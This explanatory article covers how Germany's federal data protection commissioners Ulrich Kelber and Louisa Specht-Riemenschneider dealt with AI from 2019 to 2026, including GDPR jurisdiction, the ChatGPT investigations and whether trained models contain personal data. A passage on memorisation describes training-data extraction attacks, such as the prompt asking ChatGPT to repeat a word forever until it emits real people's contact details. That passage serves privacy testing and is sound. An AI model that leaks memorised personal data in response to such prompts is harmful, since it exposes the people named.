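# Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioners on AI: Ulrich Kelber and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, 2019–2026

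## What the Federal Commissioner can and cannot do about AI

The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information heads Germany's federal data protection authority, which has about 350 staff in Bonn and Berlin. The German abbreviation BfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority. The BfDI enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on processing personal data, but only against some organisations, mainly federal ministries and agencies, telecoms companies and postal companies. Ulrich Kelber held the post from 2019 to 2024 and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider from September 2024 to September 2026. During those years, the general public began using large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The American company OpenAI launched the best-known service based on them, ChatGPT, on 30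 November 2022. Neither commissioner had the power to investigate or fine OpenAI, and that limit explains much of what they did about AI.

### The office and its holders

The post dates from 1978. According to the BfDI's *Tasks and powers*, the federal government proposes a candidate and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, votes without a debate. The candidate needs the votes of more than half of all members, present or not. A term lasts five years, and the Bundestag can renew it once. The Federal Data Protection Act, in the Berlin data protection commissioner's edition (BlnBDI, *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, 2025), requires candidates to be at least 35 and to have working experience of data protection law. Nobody may give the commissioner instructions. The Federal President can dismiss a commissioner only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the office.

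In practice the governing parties choose the candidate. Kelber, a computer scientist, was a former Social Democratic (SPD) member of the Bundestag, and the government did not nominate him for a second term. Specht-Riemenschneider was a law professor who belonged to no party. Rath (2026) recalls in *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* that the liberal FDP and the Greens proposed her. She took office on 3 September 2024 and left early for health reasons. The conservative CDU/CSU proposed her successor, Moritz Hennemann, a professor of civil, information and media law at Freiburg. The Bundestag elected him in June 2026 by 391 votes to 122, with 77 abstentions, and he took office in late September. Dachwitz (2026) noted in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt* that there was no public call for applications.

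### Powers over federal bodies

The BfDI's *Competence of the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* lists the bodies the office supervises, including ministries, the federal security authorities, job centres, the federal pension insurer, most statutory health insurers, and state-owned banks such as KfW. The office also supervises the states' tax offices insofar as they apply the federal tax code. It supervises telecoms and postal companies only for the data they process to provide those services, so another authority is responsible if a phone company uses software to sort job applications.

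Within this jurisdiction, the commissioner has broad powers. A ministry has to answer questions, give access to its files and data-processing programs, and let the commissioner's staff into the building at any time, even if nobody suspects a breach. A commissioner who finds a breach can issue a warning or reprimand, order the ministry to change the processing or to correct or erase data, or ban the processing outright.

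These powers are weaker against a ministry, though. Before issuing most orders, the commissioner must notify the body that oversees the offender and give it time to comment, unless the matter is urgent. The Act exempts public authorities from fines, so the BfDI can fine only telecoms and postal companies and federal enterprises that compete in the market. Section 20 of the Act, in the BlnBDI edition, also forbids a data protection authority to declare an order against another authority immediately enforceable. A lawsuit in a German administrative court normally suspends the order it challenges, so a ministry that sued over a ban on its chatbot could generally keep the chatbot running until the court ruled. Where the GDPR does not apply, as with the intelligence services, the Act's general rule lets the commissioner issue only warnings and formal objections, to which the responsible ministry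 must reply.

The power to give opinions is not limited in this way. Without being asked, the commissioner may write to the Bundestag, the government or the public on any question about the protection of personal data, and can therefore take a position on ChatGPT without supervising the company behind it.

### The states, the DSK and the EDPB

The data protection authorities of the sixteen states (Länder) supervise most private companies, as well as clubs, associations and freelancers. Bavaria has two such authorities, one solely for the private sector. The federal government wants to move the supervision of companies to the BfDI, but the states oppose this. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* that Hennemann was still reminding journalists in October 2026 that the states were mostly responsible for this work.

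Germany's federal and state data protection authorities interpret the same law, and they coordinate their interpretations through the Data Protection Conference (DSK). It publishes resolutions on policy, decisions on how to interpret the law, and guidance papers for organisations that process data. The DSK's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung* (2023), give the federation and each state one vote, for a total of seventeen. Members seek consensus first. If they cannot reach it, most positions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but a resolution needs at least twelve votes. A member in the minority can insist that the published text name it as a dissenter.

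The DSK cannot compel a member that disagrees. Its rules provide only that members "should" accept the majority's decision. The HBDI's *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), a list of reform proposals on the Hesse data protection commissioner's website, calls for a statutory basis for the DSK and for binding majority decisions. As of August 2026, then, the DSK had neither. The BfDI can use a DSK paper on AI to bring its views to private companies all over Germany only if enough state authorities share them, and only the state authorities can enforce the paper against those companies.

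The corresponding body at EU level is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. lexmea's *Art. 72 DSGVO* gives the basic voting rule as a simple majority of the members. Germany has one vote, which the BfDI casts as the joint representative of all the German authorities. The Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) elects the head of a state authority as deputy. The deputy can take over the negotiations and the vote on matters that belong to the states alone.

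In the EDPB, the BfDI is bound by a position settled among the federal and state authorities. They first try to agree on one. If they fail, the authority leading the case makes a proposal or, if there is no lead authority, the BfDI and the deputy make one together; a simple majority of the authorities can replace it with another. The BfDI may therefore have to defend a position in Brussels after voting against it in Germany. The seat is still valuable because EDPB positions steer the authorities that do supervise the large AI companies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its work on the training of generative AI as following on from the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI.

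### Where the GDPR meets a trained model

BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, distinguishes between training an AI model and using it. In training, a learning procedure uses data to adjust the model's parameters, which are numbers, step by step. Developers then usually freeze the parameters. In use, somebody types in a prompt and the model computes an output. The GDPR applies to both stages wherever they involve personal data, but its rules presuppose something like a filing system, where an organisation knows what it holds on whom, and a language model fits that description badly.

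**Personal data** means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Even without a name, an online identifier or a location can be enough to single someone out. The training texts contain such data. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), from a group that coordinated national investigations of the service, starts from the premise that developers train these models on huge amounts of data, including personal data. The finished model is a harder case because it consists of parameters rather than stored documents. Whether those parameters contain personal data became a central dispute of Specht-Riemenschneider's term.

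Processing personal data also requires a **legal basis**. Consent is one, but a developer that collects text from the open web would have to ask millions of people whom it cannot list. A public body can rely on the need to carry out its official task, which raises the question of whether a ministry needs a language model for that task. Companies mostly rely on **legitimate interests**, a basis that public authorities may not use for their official tasks. The company must pursue a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Weighing these interests is manageable for a shop with a customer list but harder for a developer using web text, because the text includes strangers who appear in news reports or forum posts about an illness, and most of them don't know that their data is being processed.

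**Purpose limitation** requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. Somebody who answered a question in a hobby forum in 2012 wrote the answer for that forum. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly specify a purpose much narrower than "producing text", because people will later use the same model to draft letters, summarise files and write code.

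The **accuracy** principle requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. A language model generates a probable continuation of a text, so it can give a real person a false birth date or criminal record even if every sentence in its training data was true. In May 2024, the EDPB taskforce found that OpenAI's warnings to users about such errors helped avoid misunderstandings but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

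The same problem affects the rights of individuals. The GDPR gives people the right to access their data and to have it corrected or erased. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a case in which a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI in June 2023 for, among other things, a copy of all personal data that it had used to train any model. OpenAI answered that its training data did not link information to identities and had no index like a search engine's. The company could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and it did not find the complainant's. But it conceded that such a search could not find every passage about a person.

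Access was thus only partly possible, and correction and erasure are harder still. A model has no entry for a person that an employee could open and amend. Deleting a document from the training data does not change a model already trained on it, so the developer has to retrain the model, alter it in some other way, or filter its output. When the Dutch complainant objected to the use of their data for training, OpenAI offered to filter the verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from the person's account. The Irish authority treated the matter as settled after the complainant stopped replying, and did not decide whether such an offer satisfies the GDPR.

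### The AI Act alongside the GDPR

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and applies alongside the GDPR. It is a product-safety law that sorts AI systems by risk, prohibits some practices, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as certain uses in policing, migration and justice. Each member state names market surveillance authorities, which check compliance and can order corrections or withdrawal. In Germany this is mainly the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator of telecoms, energy and post, under a law of July 2026 that followed a long contest over the role. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law unaffected, apart from a few narrow special provisions, and recital 157 preserves the tasks, powers and independence of the data protection authorities. BayLDA concludes that a company whose AI system processes personal data has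 to comply with both laws. It adds that the risk management required by the AI Act overlaps heavily with the impact assessment required by the GDPR.

### One chatbot, three authorities

Which authority is responsible under the GDPR depends first on the **controller**, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. The same chatbot can therefore fall under three different authorities.

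If a federal ministry uses an AI tool to summarise letters from citizens, the ministry is the data controller for that use and the BfDI supervises it. The commissioner can ask which letters the staff enter, whether the provider keeps the text, and why the ministry needs the tool for its task. The commissioner can order the ministry to stop but cannot fine it, and the ministry can challenge the order in court.

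If a machine-building company in Cologne uses the chatbot for letters from its customers, the BfDI has no jurisdiction, even though the technology and the risk to the letter-writers may be identical. The state commissioner of North Rhine-Westphalia in Düsseldorf is responsible, and can issue the same kinds of order and, unlike the BfDI in the ministry's case, impose a fine. Under the GDPR, fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

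Finally, a resident of Cologne complains about OpenAI because ChatGPT produces false statements about them. Until early 2024 OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, and each national authority could open its own investigation, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's European establishment, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, so the Irish authority became the lead. Investigations opened before that date did not end automatically, as the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes. Italy's authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15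 million, but a court annulled the fine.

The resident can complain to the authority in Düsseldorf, which brings in the Irish one, instead of writing to Dublin themselves. If they write to the BfDI by mistake, the Federal Data Protection Act requires it to pass the complaint to the authority of a state where the company has an establishment or, if there is none, the state where the complainant lives. The process can be slow. The Dutch complaint about OpenAI arrived in October 2023, reached Dublin in April 2024 and ended with a formal record in May 2025. The Irish authority also opens its own cases on AI training. In April 2025 it announced an inquiry into the social network X's use of European users' data to train generative models.

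The BfDI still has two roles in such a case. It runs the office through which German authorities communicate with their counterparts abroad. It also casts Germany's single vote on the EDPB, which issues a binding decision if another national authority objects to the Irish authority's proposed decision and the two cannot settle the dispute.

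## Ulrich Kelber, 2019–2024: from general AI principles to ChatGPT

In April 2019, during Kelber's first months in office, the DSK met at Hambach Castle and agreed on seven requirements for AI. ChatGPT was more than three years away, and the authorities mostly had in mind systems built for one task. The *Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), known in English as the Hambach Declaration, mentions neural networks that recognise tumours, software that detects depression from a person's voice, and a tool for rating job applications.

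The company behind that last tool trained it on the applications of people it had hired, who were mostly men. The tool then rated women much lower, although sex was not one of its criteria and was not in the data.

### The seven requirements

1. AI must not turn people into objects. A machine alone may not take a decision that has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly serious way. The person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.
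2. Organisations may use AI only for purposes that the constitution allows, and purpose limitation still applies, including when they reuse personal data for training.
3. AI must be transparent and explainable. An organisation has to be able to explain how the system reached a result as well as the result itself.
4. AI must avoid discrimination. Because bias can be hidden, organisations have to assess the risk before they use a system and keep checking afterwards.
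5. Organisations may process only as much personal data as they need. Sometimes anonymous data will be enough.
6. Somebody must be responsible. The parties involved have to work out who that is and communicate it clearly, and they will usually need a data protection impact assessment.
7. AI needs technical and organisational standards. The DSK conceded that no specific ones existed yet.

The DSK derived the list from existing data protection law and stressed in its press release (2019) that organisations already had to comply. In a comment published by the consultancy Aphaia, Kelber called the declaration a "clear signal" for AI that respects fundamental rights. In November 2019 the DSK followed up with *Empfehlungen für eine datenschutzkonforme Gestaltung von KI-Systemen* (2019), which sets out technical and organisational measures for each phase of an AI system's life.

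The requirements suit a tumour detector better than a general-purpose chatbot, which has no comparably narrow purpose. But one DSK warning, under the seventh requirement, also applies to chatbots: data does not become pseudonymous just because an individual seems to disappear in a large mass of it.

### AI in police work

Kelber's next big AI project concerned the federal security authorities, which he did supervise. On 30 September 2021, he opened a consultation on AI in law enforcement and public safety, according to *KI zur Strafverfolgung und Gefahrenabwehr* (2021), a notice on datensicherheit.de. He published the results in April 2022.

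His main conclusion was that the authorities were already using AI although nobody had settled the basic legal questions. IAPP's *BfDI publishes report on AI, calls for legislative review* (2022) quotes the report's demand for a "comprehensive, empirical and interdisciplinary inventory by the legislature". Kelber wanted parliament to make the necessary decisions soon and data protection authorities to be able to inspect AI applications "comprehensively". He also thought he had too little power to correct unlawful practices in policing.

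This argument differed from the Hambach Declaration, in which the authorities held that existing law already set out what organisations had to do. Kelber thought that the law for the police left too much undecided and that a regulator could not fill the gap.

### The Italian order and the German response

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT until the authority finished its investigation. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the order's four grounds. OpenAI did not properly inform the people whose data it collected, and it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's output about people was sometimes false, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its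 own terms excluded children under 13.

The first three grounds also protect people who have never used ChatGPT.

A data breach shortly before the order had added to the pressure. iTnews Asia's *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief* reports that some users saw parts of other people's conversations. For nine hours, the exposed data also included names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate.

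On Monday 3 April the German newspaper Handelsblatt published Kelber's comments on the case. "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany," he said, adding that it would be a matter for the states. He was right about the law, since the Garante had used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which gives the German state authorities the same power. Kelber himself had no jurisdiction over OpenAI. He announced no plan to block ChatGPT, as both iTnews Asia and The Jerusalem Post made clear in the body of their articles, though headlines like the one in iTnews Asia made his remark sound like a threat to ban it.

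Kelber asked Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, for more information about its order, and the French and Irish authorities contacted it too. The German state authorities put their own questions to OpenAI.

OpenAI told the Garante that its training data came from publicly available internet data, data licensed from third parties, and data from users and its own trainers. The company relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It also said that it left out websites with large amounts of personal data and used software to remove personal information. But in early 2024 the Garante concluded that the available evidence pointed to breaches of the GDPR, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*.

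### What the EDPB's taskforce found

The EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce in 2023, as several national authorities were investigating OpenAI. In January 2024 it specified the taskforce's mandate, which was to exchange information about the investigations, coordinate public statements, and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. The national authorities kept the power to issue orders and fines.

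The taskforce published its interim report on 23 May 2024. The report criticised the accuracy of ChatGPT's output and also covered three issues that affect any developer of a language model.

The first was scraping, the automated mass collection of text from websites. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* highlights the recommendation that developers delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training. This recommendation is demanding, given that OpenAI could not reliably find every passage about a single complainant.

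The taskforce also said that OpenAI cannot make users responsible for what they type in. People will enter personal data into a chatbot offered to the public, and OpenAI has to make sure that its service complies with the GDPR when they do.

The last issue was the rights of individuals. OpenAI suggested that people ask for erasure when it could not correct a false statement about them. Global Relay reads this to mean that, in practice, they could stop ChatGPT from repeating the error but could not get it to give the right information. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The Decoder thought this sentence could have far-reaching consequences.

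These were preliminary views. The national investigations were still under way, and the taskforce described its findings as a "common denominator" among the authorities, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

### Kelber's position on generative AI

Kelber gave his fullest account of generative AI to the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2023, less than two months after the Italian order. He responded to the committee's questions in the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023) and joined the hearing by video two days later. He declined to answer seven of the eighteen questions, including those on economic forecasts and public money for computing centres, because they were outside his remit.

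Kelber's starting point was that the GDPR already covered foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products, whenever they involved personal data. He wanted the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, to add clear duties for developers of these models and penalties for breaching those duties.

Kelber wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data and any selection they had made among them. One of his reasons was that the choice of texts shapes a model's "world view", so a buyer who doesn't know what went into a model cannot judge whether it is suitable. He also argued that children's data should generally not be used for training, and that developers should have to show credibly how they had kept it out. But he opposed making users identify themselves to prove their age, because that would make anonymous use impossible.

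He also saw a practical problem with individual rights. If a shop, a bank and an airline all ran chatbots on the same foundation model, and the model made the same false claim about someone, that person would have to complain to all three, and then to every company that adopted the model later. Kelber therefore wanted the company the person deals with to be able to put that person's rights into effect, using procedures that the model's developer would have to build and document.

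At the hearing he used his own CV to illustrate the accuracy problem. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records that he had asked ChatGPT to write it, and that almost everything except his current job was invented. Kelber is a computer scientist who had worked at an AI research institute, but ChatGPT described him as a lawyer who had been a professor's assistant. He found this ridiculous in his own case, but asked what would happen if someone used such a text to decide whether to give a person a job, a flat or an insurance policy.

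For the workplace, Kelber advised that employees needed a legal basis for entering personal data into generative AI and that employers had to train them. Word processors and search engines were starting to include it, so employees could easily enter personal data without thinking about it.

Kelber was cautious about technical fixes for fake content. A watermark works only if the provider of the AI tool cooperates, and freely available models made that unlikely. The opposite approach, a digital signature that proves a photo came from a real camera, could identify the camera's owner and endanger whistleblowers. He preferred a simple duty to label content that is mainly AI-generated, together with public education.

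The committee also asked about the open letter in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Like the institute, Kelber wanted strong regulation and competent authorities, but he doubted that the pause would achieve much without coordinated work on those aims. He also rejected the letter's concern that AI systems could not be reliably controlled. He wrote that they could be with suitable regulation and oversight, but gave no technical reasons.

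### Regulation and innovation

Other experts at the hearing worried more about the burden of regulation. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, noted that Google's chatbot Bard was available in 180 countries but not in the EU, and he feared that only Google and Microsoft could easily afford the fixed costs of compliance. Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, complained that compliance was taking creative energy his industry needed for new products. They were criticising the planned AI Act rather than Kelber's authority, but he addressed the same concern when he spoke after them.

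Kelber said the law had to make innovation possible and protect it. He supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under an authority's supervision, and wanted no barriers to market entry for the large majority of low-risk uses. He conceded a weakness in data protection law, which in his view leaves all the liability with the last company in the chain. He considered the GDPR a good basis but said companies needed clearer and more specific rules to bring AI to market. He also offered to take on some of the supervision under the AI Act, and the DSK (2024) took a position on that supervision a year later.

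### The Berlin Group

Kelber also chaired the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology, usually called the Berlin Group. Its members, data protection authorities and independent experts from many countries, write papers on new technologies. The BfDI runs the group's secretariat.

The Garante hosted the group's meeting in Rome in June 2023. According to the BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* (2023), the Garante told the more than 40 participants about its action against ChatGPT, and the group chose generative AI as one of its two new topics. The BfDI's *Berlin Group with new projects and working papers* (2024) reports that the group adopted a paper on large language models in Oslo a year later, subject to a written vote of all members.

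IWGDPT's *Working Paper on Large Language Models (LLMs)* came out on 6 December 2024, three months after Specht-Riemenschneider took office. It covers the data protection risks of language models and ways to reduce them. The group took 18 months from choosing the topic to publishing the paper, and most of the work fell in Kelber's term.

### The DSK's checklist of May 2024

By 2024 the more immediate question for many companies and public bodies was whether they were allowed to use a chatbot at work. The DSK answered it on 6 May 2024 with a guidance paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), which follows an organisation from choosing an AI application to introducing and using it. The paper concentrates on language models and is mainly for the organisations that use them, not for developers.

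An organisation should write down the intended use before choosing a system, because otherwise nobody can check whether the processing is necessary. The organisation needs a legal basis for every step that involves personal data. A public body, such as a federal ministry, must also stay within its statutory tasks, and a particularly intrusive use may require a specific law.

The authorities prefer closed systems, in which a limited group of users controls the inputs and outputs and the provider does not train on them. The provider of an open system on the internet may use one person's inputs to answer someone else.

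With a few exceptions, a human must make any decision that has legal effects and must have real freedom to depart from the AI's suggestion. An employer breaks the law if a system evaluates job applications and sends interview invitations by itself. Having an employee click "approve" under time pressure is not enough either.

When introducing the system, the organisation should decide who is responsible for what, set internal rules with examples of permitted and forbidden uses and, in many cases, carry out an impact assessment. It should also give staff work accounts, preferably without their names, so that the provider cannot profile individual employees.

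Staff then have to be careful about what they type, and deleting names is often not enough. The DSK gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to draft a mediocre reference for a customer adviser at a particular car dealership. The adviser may be identifiable if it is clear which company sent the request and when. A harmless question can also produce personal data, as when a football coach asks an AI tool to suggest the best players for the line-up. Staff have to check such results for errors and discrimination before using them.

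Under the guidance, an organisation must be able to correct false personal data, for example by retraining the model. A filter that suppresses an unwanted answer can help the person concerned, but the DSK does not generally regard it as erasure, because the model may still contain the data behind the answer.

The DSK also said organisations should ask whether the developer trained the model lawfully. They usually have no influence over the training, but they must ensure that mistakes made in it do not affect their own processing. The DSK told them to check whether the finished model itself contains personal data, but did not explain how.

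## Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, 2024–2026: personal data in language models

When Specht-Riemenschneider took office in September 2024, Germany's data protection authorities had not agreed on whether a trained language model itself contains personal data or only its training texts and outputs do. If the model contains such data, an organisation needs a legal basis just to store and run it, and people have rights over their data in it.

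### Three views of the trained model

The Hamburg data protection authority's *Discussion Paper* (HmbBfDI, July 2024) argues that storing a language model is not "processing" under the GDPR, because the model stores no personal data. Training splits texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On this view, the GDPR still covers the training, the prompts and the outputs. People can complain about a chatbot's false statement, but they have no right to have anything erased from the model. A company also does not break the law merely by using a model that its developer trained unlawfully.

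The EDPB did not accept this as a general rule. Under its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from the model directly or that a user could obtain such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and they decide case by case based on the developer's documentation. The GDPR applies to a model that fails this test.

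Specht-Riemenschneider sided with the EDPB. Two members of her staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), noted in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that the view that models are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's opinion. But the BfDI did not claim that every model contains personal data.

In a 2025 speech, covered in heise online's *BfDI*, she rejected an "absolute infection thesis", under which unlawful training automatically makes every later use of the model unlawful. If a link to individuals can be practically excluded, she argued, the model is anonymous and the unlawful training no longer matters for its use. Until then, the system would have to be "sealed off". This is stricter than Hamburg's view for a company that buys a model, because the company can ignore how the developer trained it only if the model is anonymous.

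### How personal data gets into a model and out again

Bortnikov and Gosten note that Meta trained its model Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually scrape such text from the internet, and the personal data in it has no fixed structure, so software cannot reliably find it all. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, the privacy researcher Ted points out that a string of digits may be a timestamp or a national identification number, and that a description of a person may come from a short story or from a harassment campaign against someone real. Trying to remove everything that might be personal data would badly damage the model and still miss many cases. When in doubt, the BfDI's staff therefore assume that personal data remains in the training data.

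The model then turns tokens into vectors, which are rows of numbers. In the staff's simplified example, the German abbreviation for AI becomes 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, but real models use far longer rows. Training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody can find a name by looking at them, but the right prompt can make the model reproduce a passage from its training data. This is memorisation, a term the BfDI deliberately uses broadly to include outputs that reproduce a passage's meaning but not its exact words.

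The staff cite published experiments as evidence. In one, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2023 to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced pieces of its training data, including contact details of real people. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that larger models memorise more, and that a model is more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in the training data.

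Ted doubts that developers can get rid of memorisation. Users want a model to know how old a celebrity is, and no clear line separates celebrities from everybody else. Models also seem to need some word-for-word memorisation to learn to write plausible language, although researchers do not yet fully understand why.

The BfDI's consultation, held in summer 2025, produced a list of countermeasures. They help to different degrees:

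| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources carefully and removing duplicates | Reduces the personal data in the training set and the repetition that encourages memorisation | A lot of personal data remains |
| Removing names, phone numbers and other identifiers | Takes out the most obvious personal data | People may still be recognisable from the context |
| Differential privacy during fine-tuning | Adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model | Does not protect data from the original training |
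| Training the model to withhold personal data | Makes such outputs rarer | The data may still be in the model |
| Output filters | Block some outputs before the user sees them | The filter can miss things, and the model does not change |
| Access controls | Limit who can try to extract data | The model does not change |

Organisations can also test a model by attacking it, either with prompts designed to draw out personal data or by estimating from its behaviour whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A newer method estimates how likely the model is to reproduce a given text within a certain number of attempts. But Ted points out that attacks keep improving, so a test shows only the minimum a model has memorised. Attacks can therefore prove that a model contains personal data but not that it is anonymous, which makes it hard to be confident that a model passes the EDPB's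 test.

### The consultation of 2025

The BfDI opened its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (BfDI, 2025) on 10 July 2025. Specht-Riemenschneider said she wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations" and needed help from providers and researchers to do so. The deadline was 10 August, but the authority accepted replies until the end of August.

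The consultation had seven specific questions and one open one. They covered when a model is anonymous, what respondents do to prevent memorisation, how high respondents think the risk of extraction is and how they measure it, how much personal data models memorise, and how respondents handle requests for access, correction or erasure.

A prompt sets off a calculation with the model's parameters, which include memorised data. The BfDI asked whether this calculation processes the memorised data even if the output mentions nobody. Ted answered with a plain yes. If that is correct, an organisation would need a legal basis for processing that data even when an employee asks for a cake recipe.

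The BfDI evaluated thirty replies. More than half came from business, with trade associations alone accounting for 36 per cent. Academics sent 13 per cent and civil society groups 7 per cent. Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results in January 2026:

- **Anonymity:** Two thirds wanted to assess each model according to its risk. One sixth thought language models were never anonymous, and one sixth thought they always were.
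- **Extraction:** 37 per cent called the risk real or high and 27 per cent called it low. Another 9 per cent denied that extracted text was personal data at all, because the model had newly generated it. The others said that safeguards reduced the risk or that it varied.
- **Individual rights:** 76 per cent preferred measures in the system around the model, such as filters. Only 4 per cent considered "machine unlearning", which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, usable.

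There were few replies and many came from businesses, so these figures show what the participants wanted, not how risky the models are.

In their replies, industry groups gave different arguments for leniency. The industry federation BDI's *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen verhältnismäßig und risikobasiert umsetzen* (2025) describes language models as storing no data, unlike classic databases. The internet industry association eco compared using a model to using anonymised data, arguing that models usually have no access to the raw data after training and their outputs contain no personal information. The extraction experiments contradict the claim about outputs. The digital business association BVDW (2025) relied on a combination of safeguards, from data selection to output filters and simulated attacks. This fits the EDPB's test better, since such safeguards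 can make extraction less likely. The technology association Bitkom (2025) asked for practical rules that distinguish between cases and suit the whole economy.

Pesch (2025), a legal scholar, began by distinguishing pre-trained models, which developers train on very large and varied datasets for many purposes, from models that somebody then fine-tunes for a particular field. The distinction matters for data protection. Ted sees no realistic way to anonymise a model trained on the whole web, but an organisation that fine-tunes it with a smaller, well-understood dataset can protect that dataset.

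Supporters of leniency included the civil society group D64 as well as industry. D64 warned in its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that strict anonymisation could leave language models unable to represent and connect knowledge about the real world.

The BfDI rejected the claim that models are always anonymous, but its staff presented most of the other results as opinions without choosing between them. Its practical conclusions are in a guide for federal bodies.

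### A ministry and its case files

The BfDI published the 46-page guide on 22 December 2025. According to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*, the guide covers both the training and the use of language models and suggests ways to reduce the main risks. Suppose a federal ministry wants to fine-tune an existing model on old case files so that it can draft letters to citizens.

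The ministry first needs a legal basis. It would probably rely on its public task, but would have to show that it needs personal data from old files to train a drafting tool. Purpose limitation is also a problem, because citizens provided their data so that the ministry could decide their cases. If the files include health data or political opinions, the GDPR allows the ministry to use that data only in narrow circumstances. Ten days before the guide came out, the DSK had said that this kind of project, an internal model for a special field built with data collected for other purposes, might need a new legal basis. A careful ministry would therefore ask the BfDI before it started, and Specht-Riemenschneider offered to examine specific projects.

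The original developer may have left personal data in the model, and the ministry can do little about that except choose the model carefully. Loschelder's *Handreichung der BfDI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guide, mentions the advice to use smaller models where possible, because they are less likely to memorise data unintentionally. The ministry has more control over memorised data that comes from its own files. It can remove names, phone numbers and tax numbers, replace other identifiers with pseudonyms, and use differential privacy. Afterwards it should restrict access to the model, filter its outputs and regularly simulate attacks on it. A model that only a few caseworkers can use is less exposed than a public chatbot, but a caseworker might still see details from a stranger's file.

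Transparency is difficult because nobody can fully explain how the model produces a particular sentence. The ministry can still explain which files it used, for what purpose and with what safeguards. The GDPR generally requires the ministry to inform people before using their data for a new purpose.

If a citizen then asks for erasure, the ministry can delete the citizen's file from the training set, unless it has a duty to keep it there, but that does not change the finished model. It can filter the citizen's name out of the outputs, which some respondents to the consultation called treating the symptoms. It can also fine-tune the original model again without the file. This costs much less than training a large model from scratch, so it makes sense to keep the original model and a record of the files used. The new version may still contain information about the citizen from the developer's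 training data.

### Early advice and the ReguLab

Specht-Riemenschneider explained her general approach in an interview in the BfDI's activity report for 2025, the *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). She said that principles such as transparency and purpose limitation come from a law developed fifty years ago for very different kinds of data processing. She called the trade-off between these principles and the benefits of AI the great question of our time, but did not want to treat a useful technology as disreputable in itself. She was also open to training AI on personal data, and shared the EDPB's view that a company may base such training on carefully weighed legitimate interests. Companies such as eBay and the medical booking service Doctolib were already training AI on personal data, though heise online noted that experts doubted whether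 this complied with the GDPR.

She wanted her authority to advise developers before they made expensive decisions, so she set up the ReguLab, a sandbox in which BfDI staff accompany a project for several months. It opened in early 2026 and is separate from the sandboxes provided for in the AI Act. Federal bodies, research institutions and companies can apply if their project raises a basic data protection question and they are willing to work openly with the authority. The BfDI prefers projects whose results will help many others.

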